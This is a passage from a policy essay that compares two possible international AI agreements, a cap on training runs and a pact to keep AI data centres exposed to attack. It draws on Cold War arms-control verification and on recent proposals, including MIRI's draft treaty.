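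A complete ban was simpler to check than a numerical limit, because a single banned missile was evidence of a violation. But inspectors still had to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones. The banned Soviet SS-20 had three warheads and resembled the permitted SS-25, which had one. Inspectors could tell them apart by using a neutron detector on the closed canister, since three warheads produce a different pattern of radiation from one. The test identified the missile without revealing its warhead design. Daley recommends keeping evidence of compliance separate from secrets in the same way for AI.

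The INF Treaty also had a problem with completeness. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have several dozen SS-23 missiles, a banned Soviet type that the Soviet Union had not mentioned in the negotiations. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. Political change in Eastern Europe revealed the missiles, after inspectors had spent more than a year checking the sites on the agreed list.

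START I, signed in 1991, finally allowed inspectors to count warheads on deployed missiles. Each side declared how many warheads each type of missile carried. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and see its front end with the nose cone removed. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

Ten inspections a year could be enough for many hundreds of missiles because they worked as a random sample. For example, if a state had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, rising to about 96% after three years.

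START I also covered missiles on trucks and trains, which could move between satellite passes. The treaty confined truck-mounted launchers to small declared areas when they weren't on exercises or other permitted trips. At the other side's request, the owner had to bring some of them into the open, where satellites could count them. Mobile air defences near AI sites pose a similar problem, and a state might also agree to display those. But a display would show only where the declared launchers were, so a rival would still have to look for undeclared ones.

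### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests show that a disagreement over inspections can prevent an agreement. Daley writes that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The two sides also disagreed about how to conduct the visits and how to word the treaty.

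The technical difference between three and seven inspections a year was small. If one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year was a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. In practice inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no one could determine from science alone what chance of detection was enough.

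Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was possible in principle, but digging the cavity and containing the explosion might have created other evidence. According to Daley, opponents stressed assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. The two sides could easily argue in the same way over how small a hidden AI cluster inspectors must be able to find.

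The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. States could detect most of the banned tests from outside a country's borders, partly because explosions in the air spread radioactive dust.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. To check compliance, each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from the strength of their tremors. American analysts at first tended to overestimate Soviet tests, because the rock at the main Soviet site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with much stronger verification provisions. A cap on AI training would also use a measurable stand-in for what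 governments fear, and the accuracy of that stand-in would depend on details that are hard to see from outside.

An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force. Daley takes this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but doubts that there is that much time for AI.

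### What the record says about vulnerability and capability

The table sorts the main examples by what the treaty limited and whether satellites and other remote sensors could check it.

| Type of limit | Could usually check from outside | Hard to check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on defence, which kept states vulnerable | Large radars; fixed ABM launch sites | Upgraded air defence missiles; laboratory research |
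| Limits on weapons, which restricted capability | Missile silos; submarines; nuclear tests in the air | Warheads on a missile; stored missiles; small underground tests |

How easily a limit could be verified depended more on how visible the limited object was than on whether it served offence or defence. The United States could check caps on silos and radars equally easily, but it struggled with hidden warheads and hidden improvements to air defences.

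For AI, this history supports the claim that a rival could see a data centre being buried, because the construction would resemble that of a radar or silo. It also supports the objection for a crude cap, because closing a large data centre or dismantling its cooling towers would be visible from outside, and a total ban on running certain chips would have some of the simplicity of the INF Treaty for inspectors. A fine-grained training cap is more like the limits on warheads. Negotiators left warheads uncontrolled in 1972, used counting rules in 1979 and agreed to look inside missiles in 1991, but those inspections began only after START I took effect in 1994.

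These dates reflect politics as well as technical difficulty. Khrushchev had been willing to accept a few inspections in 1963, but later Soviet governments refused most proposals for them until Gorbachev changed course. Inspectors were at work within a few years of that change. If Washington and Beijing both decided they needed a training cap, they might also move much faster than the 22 years from the Interim Agreement to START I's entry into force. But inspectors counting warheads needed little more than access, while verifying a training cap would require equipment that doesn't yet exist.

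The treaties are less helpful for verifying that nothing is undeclared, which both AI agreements require. Negotiators mostly avoided this problem by limiting silos, submarines and radars, which were hard to hide, and accepting uncertainty about stored missiles. They could accept this uncertainty because the two countries had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a hundred undeclared interceptors would not have protected either country, and a few dozen undeclared missiles did not change the balance of power. However, a single hidden AI site with enough chips could defeat the purpose of either AI agreement.

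### Where AI sites differ from silos and radars

Cold War treaties limited objects that were nearly all military and were owned by governments. AI computing sites mostly belong to companies, which use them to serve customers. Daley places these sites between missile silos and biotechnology, because a large cluster is a visible industrial installation, like a silo, but the same building may be used for commercial, scientific and military work. A company may also have ordinary reasons to strengthen a roof or spread out its chips, whereas nobody had a commercial reason to build an anti-missile radar.

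There are also far more AI sites to watch than there were ABM sites. After 1974 each side could have one ABM deployment area, and Krasnoyarsk was one of nine similar Soviet radars. Epoch AI's database lists 86 AI data centres, and there are already more than that. Inspectors would also have to keep track of new sites opening every month.

AI sites also change faster than missile silos did. Fitting a silo with a new missile took time, and the Interim Agreement limited any increase in the silo's dimensions to 10–15%. A data centre's owner can install chips several times as powerful without enlarging the building, and can switch the site from inference to training within minutes. Treaty rules about the buildings would stay useful for longer than rules about their computing capacity.

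The ABM Treaty allowed either side to withdraw after six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A nationwide defence would have taken years to build, so the other side would still have had time to respond. On the earlier estimates, an AI site the size of Google's in Omaha could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 73 days. A state that gave six months' notice before leaving a training cap could prepare openly during that time, then finish such a run less than three months after the cap ended. Under an agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable, it could finish two such runs before the notice expired without breaking the agreement.

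## Can either agreement work without the other?

An agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable would let each state attack its rival's projects, but neither would learn from it which projects were dangerous. Each state would therefore also need at least a rough idea of what its rival's AI can do. A training cap would need some means of enforcement, because inspectors could report a breach but couldn't stop it. The cap comes closer to working on its own, since verifying it would give each state a list of the other's sites, which it could use to attack them after a breach.

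### Knowing when to attack

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why a state might misjudge its rival's progress. First, spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for analysts to follow. Third, work on superintelligence will probably be spread over many laboratories and sites. Fourth, a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it too, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as hostile.

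Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a powerful new model design altogether. False alarms could be common simply because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 50 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance, and judges each correctly 90% of the time. It will probably flag the real one, but also about five harmless ones. A flagged project has only about a 16% chance of being the real one.

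In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis doubts that anyone could draw a usable red line around automated AI research. Developers improve AI in general ways, so a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. They can't predict how good the next model will be at a particular task, and they often make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

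A state could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable and usually traceable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly argues that there is no obvious threshold. He quotes a commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and another RAND colleague, in which they warned that the two sides could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

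Inspections would help, but this is where Abecassis's charge of circularity applies, since MAIM's supporters expect to win inspections by threatening to attack.

If these critics are right, agreed vulnerability requires two sets of checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the sites are exposed, concentrated and fully declared, and someone has to find out what the AI systems there can do. The second task could be harder than verifying a cap. MAIM's main red line is a fleet of AI systems doing research with no people involved, and much of that work would be inference, which means running existing models rather than training new ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider it much easier to check whether anyone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing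 one isn't doing dangerous work. An agreement meant to avoid workload verification could therefore require a harder kind of workload verification than a cap does.

At least one defender of MAIM seems to accept that some workload verification would be necessary. An unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states might agree to centralise their computing, leave it unhardened, and reveal how much they have, where it is and what they use it for.

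However, a government deciding whether to worry about a rival's progress can use evidence that wouldn't meet the standard of a treaty inspection, such as a spy's report that it would never publish. To accuse a state of breaking a cap, inspectors need evidence that other governments will accept.

A cap on training also requires some knowledge of AI capabilities. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an international technical body could test models trained within the limits to check whether better methods had made a permitted amount of computation dangerous. The body could spend months on these tests and then lower the cap, whereas a government relying on the vulnerability of AI sites might have only days to decide whether to start a war.

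### How access to a target can buy time

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Rivals with no understanding between them would have the same poor information and the same fear of a sudden breakthrough. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it leaves open when a government should attack.

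They also deny that deterrence requires a precise red line. Laws often require "reasonable" conduct without defining it, and people still adjust their behaviour. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. It is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use a small early attack to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. Vague limits can therefore discourage a state from racing, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular data centre has become worth bombing.

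They again answer the charge of circularity by saying that spying is enough to begin with and inspections can follow. They add that cyber commands already have every reason to prepare attacks on data centres. In their view, MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

Delaney thinks American security is unlikely to stop China from following technical developments inside American projects. But he warns that seeing what a rival has built is much easier than predicting how the technology will affect the balance of power. He also suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose giving AI projects the highest grade of cybersecurity, since weaker defences make it easier for rivals to observe the projects as well as attack them. Cyber vulnerability could therefore help rivals learn some of what they need to know about a project, which vulnerability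 to missiles would not do.

A state could partly avoid the circularity by choosing a trigger that it can observe. It could threaten to attack a large data centre if the owner began to bury it or turned away inspectors it had agreed to admit. The state could detect either without measuring any AI's capabilities. This would still be coercion, and it could lead to an attack on a state that was hiding something other than AI, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors shows.

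Another advantage of agreed vulnerability is that a state can wait for better evidence if it is sure that it will still be able to hit a project next month. Supporters could emphasize this more.

Take again the government that thinks its rival's dominance would be five times as bad as a conflict and gives an attack a 90% chance of success. Count the conflict as a cost of 1, and suppose there is a 30% chance that a certain project is a bid for dominance. The expected costs are:

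- **Never attack:** 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.
- **Attack now:** 1 + (0.3 × 0.1 × 5) = 1.15, because the government certainly pays for the conflict and the attack might fail.
- **Wait a month, learn the truth, and attack only if the project is real:** 0.3 × (1 + 0.1 × 5) = 0.45.

The government would attack if it had to decide today, even though the project is probably harmless. Being able to wait safely would more than halve its expected losses and would usually prevent a war.

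The danger of waiting is that a real project might succeed or move out of reach during the month. If the chance of this is *q*, the expected loss from waiting is 0.45 + 1.05*q*, which is less than the expected loss from attacking now as long as *q* is below two thirds. A month of spying won't always produce conclusive evidence, though. If it would expose a real project only half the time and never incriminate a harmless one, waiting is better only if *q* is below one third.

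An agreement against burying or armouring sites lowers *q*, because a state that began to dig would give its rival months or years of warning. The agreement can therefore make rough knowledge more tolerable, even if it provides none itself. Without it, a government that heard rumours of a new bunker might attack while it still could.

It also weakens one of Arnold's arguments. He describes a spiral in which each state fears that seeming close to superintelligence will provoke its rival to attack, and so decides to attack first. In a nuclear crisis, an attacker might hope to destroy the missiles that threaten it. But bombing a rival's data centres leaves the rival's missiles intact, so it doesn't protect the attacker's own data centres from retaliation. A state has less reason to rush if it can attack later and knows that an early attack won't save its own sites.

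This reasoning fails if progress is sudden. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable within minutes, hours or days. In that case, *q* could be close to one for any useful waiting period, however open the building was. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. A copied model creates a slower version of the same problem, because the developer might already have put the copy somewhere an attacker couldn't find.

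If progress is very slow, by contrast, the threat may be unnecessary. Delaney notes that a laggard could then keep up by developing or stealing similar models, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Agreed vulnerability is most useful between these extremes, when a project takes months or a few years to turn a lead into dominance. Delaney finds that range plausible, as do Hendrycks and Khoja, but a government would be relying on a forecast for its security.

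Even in that range, Delaney expects verification to determine whether the standoff lasts. If neither side can be confident that the other is complying, each has a reason to break out first. An agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable could therefore take effect without a measurement of AI progress, but it would be hard to keep stable.

### The case for protecting AI sites instead

Some critics think more information wouldn't be enough, because attacks would fail to stop a determined state. Abecassis reports that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to different companies, and an owner who noticed an attack could turn off the power. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both slowed down, but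 he had yet to see even missile strikes halt AI development.

Delaney estimates the chances of the whole sequence. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and another 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and he admits that the steps affect one another, but the figures suggest that a state shouldn't rely on exposure alone for its safety.

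Mazarr would rather make attacks pointless. He says neither country can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He proposes that the two promise not to attack each other's AI progress, stay roughly level in AI, and disperse, hide, harden and defend their computing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, drawing on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

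Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no state gets a sudden, comprehensive advantage. If he is right, leaving sites exposed invites attacks for little benefit. But if automated research produces a sudden advantage, sites that can survive an attack also protect the state that is about to dominate.

His strategy would also make a later training cap harder to verify, because inspectors can still visit a hardened data centre at a known address but can't inspect chips that are hidden and dispersed. A government that wanted to keep the option of a cap could harden its data centres but would have to avoid hiding them.

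### What a cap provides without trying

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. That goes much further than a cap on the largest models, so the treaty is a good test of how much a strict cap would depend on AI sites being vulnerable. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto.

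Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training, because 50 to 100 of them already exceeded the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. They would also make some research illegal, including work on much more efficient training and on training a model across scattered sites.

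Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A state could therefore leave smaller groups unmonitored without making it easy to train a forbidden model on any one of them.

These rules would provide much of what an agreement to keep sites vulnerable needs:

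| Condition | What the draft treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A register of all chip groups above the 16-chip limit within 120 days, with an update at least every 90 days |
| Concentration | Few enough sites for inspectors to monitor, with more consolidation if the technical body requests it |
| Exposure | Access for inspectors, but no rule against burying or armouring a facility |

Scher and colleagues intend part of this result. They write that consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and that the prospect of losing them should discourage a state from breaking the treaty. Both inspectors and attackers need the chips to be in a manageable number of places. This supports the objection to agreed vulnerability, because a state that has verified a strict cap already knows which of its rival's sites to attack.

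A treaty that limits AI training wouldn't necessarily keep AI sites vulnerable. A state could gather its chips into 500 monitored halls, which a large inspectorate could manage but which would be hard to attack. It could also put all of them in one deep bunker that inspectors can enter. To keep the sites vulnerable as well, the treaty would need to limit the number of large sites and restrict how their owners may protect them. Inspectors would already be present, so checking the sites' protection would add very little work.

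The register would also be only as complete as the search for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Enforcing the limit of 16 depends heavily on domestic police, sales records and whistleblowers, and so on a government's willingness to search its own country. Inspections and missiles are both of little use against a site that the search misses.

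### What happens when inspections fail

The draft treaty sets out steps for handling a suspected breach. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, treaty members can take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

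If these deadlines ran one after another, inspectors might not enter for seven and a half days. At the rate used earlier for Google's Omaha site, a state could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, fifty times the limit. The treaty's continuous monitoring is supposed to detect a breach at a declared site much sooner. But if the owner disabled the monitors, the complaints procedure would be too slow to enforce the limit by itself.

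The larger weakness is that the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft therefore lets a member attack without the council's prior approval if it has credible evidence of a serious breach. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but that decision also requires consensus. Enforcement against either country would ultimately depend on what the other could do alone.

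Abecassis, who criticised MAIM for relying on threats of attack, helped to draft a treaty that ultimately relies on the same threat. The positions are more consistent than they sound, because the treaty's trigger would be a breach of a measurable limit, well before anyone had automated AI research. A government would know more and have more time than under MAIM. But members would also promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, and it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise after missiles had hit its territory.

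The possible benefit of keeping AI sites vulnerable, as well as capping training, is clearest when a state withdraws from the cap. A state leaving MIRI's treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips. A state that wanted to build superintelligence would probably not comply, and could instead expel the inspectors and switch everything back on. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

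Suppose China expelled inspectors from a site that the United States knew well. American officials would know its location, how many chips it held and perhaps its floor plan. If the site was above ground, they could threaten it at once and give China a few weeks to readmit the inspectors. If China had spent the previous five years building a bunker that the cap allowed, the threat would be much weaker. In June 2025, Israel attacked many of Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined nine days later, partly to disable Fordow, which was buried too deep for Israel's bombs to reach.

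A pledge to leave sites vulnerable would therefore be a useful backup if a training cap failed. It would help even if nobody had obviously cheated, for example if the monitoring equipment turned out never to have worked properly. The government could keep its threat in reserve while engineers repaired the equipment.

The threat of attacking vulnerable AI sites doesn't protect against hidden sites or models that a developer has already copied. Carrying out an attack can also end the monitoring that the threat is supposed to support. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after disputes over inspections, and inspectors didn't return for almost four years.

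Scher and colleagues mention some less violent forms of insurance. Officials from both countries could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. Either way, a state that expelled inspectors would lose its computing without a missile strike. The parties could also keep important AI sites in third countries, whose governments could seize them.

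These would all be forms of agreed vulnerability. The licence has an advantage over a missile because the chips stop unless someone acts to keep them running. But both sides would have to trust that nobody had disabled the locks and that no hacker could trigger them. Until engineers can show that the locks meet both conditions, missiles are a cruder but more familiar guarantee.

### Which agreement should come first

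States could agree on vulnerability first, a training cap first, or both together. Each order is based on a different assumption about how soon inspectors could check workloads and how much the two governments are willing to give up.

| Order | Readiness of workload verification | Political will | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability first | Not needed at the start, but ready before AI becomes too dangerous | Enough to declare sites and leave them unprotected while training continues | Developers train a dangerous model before the cap exists |
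| Cap first | Ready, or governments switch off the chips that inspectors can't check | Enough to give up larger models and perhaps many current AI services | A state protects its sites, then expels the inspectors |
| Both together | Needed only for chips that stay on | Enough to limit training and also leave sites exposed | A dispute over one agreement delays the other |

Verifying vulnerability first fits present technology most easily, since states could begin with satellites and chip counts. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument also implies this order, because they expect deterrence to create the pressure for verification. But training would continue in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If workload verification takes two to five years to develop, that computation would fall by a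 factor of 9 to 243 before a cap could begin. Inspectors would then have to find hidden stocks of chips that were smaller by the same factor.

A cap on training cannot undo a model that already exists. If developers had already trained an AI capable of automating research, governments would have to control how people used it. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures than a cap on training. Starting with the vulnerability agreement is therefore reasonable only if dangerous capabilities are several years away, or if governments would actually use the threat of attack to delay them.

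A cap could come first even with today's technology if governments accepted a crude one. MIRI's draft requires chips to stay off if inspectors can't verify their use. A government that is frightened enough can therefore give up services it can't yet monitor instead of waiting for better equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A serious AI accident might change governments' minds before engineers could finish the monitoring equipment, and a crude cap would then be the natural first step.

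Agreeing to both training limits and site vulnerability would require the most from governments, but inspectors would have to do the shared work only once. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a similar combination as one way to uphold MAIM: a treaty with China, better verification technology, agreed red lines and perhaps deliberate vulnerability. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is another such combination.

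Such a package could be phased in. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an alternative to their main timetable, that states could declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30 days. The two governments could also promise not to bury or armour those sites. They could then introduce workload checks one site at a time, switching off only the chips that were too dangerous to leave unchecked. This plan would depend on research on verification, which Delaney recommends whether or not one favours MAIM.

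Scher and colleagues warn that a staged plan would give each side more time to hide chips before the stricter rules applied. The plan could also stall after the first stage, leaving states vulnerable with no limit on training. Even so, there is a good reason to include the promise not to bury AI sites early. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI sites probably don't exist yet but might appear as governments recognise what is at stake. A government that has spent several years and many billions of dollars on a bunker is unlikely to give it up, whereas states can still agree on a training cap after a year of failed talks.
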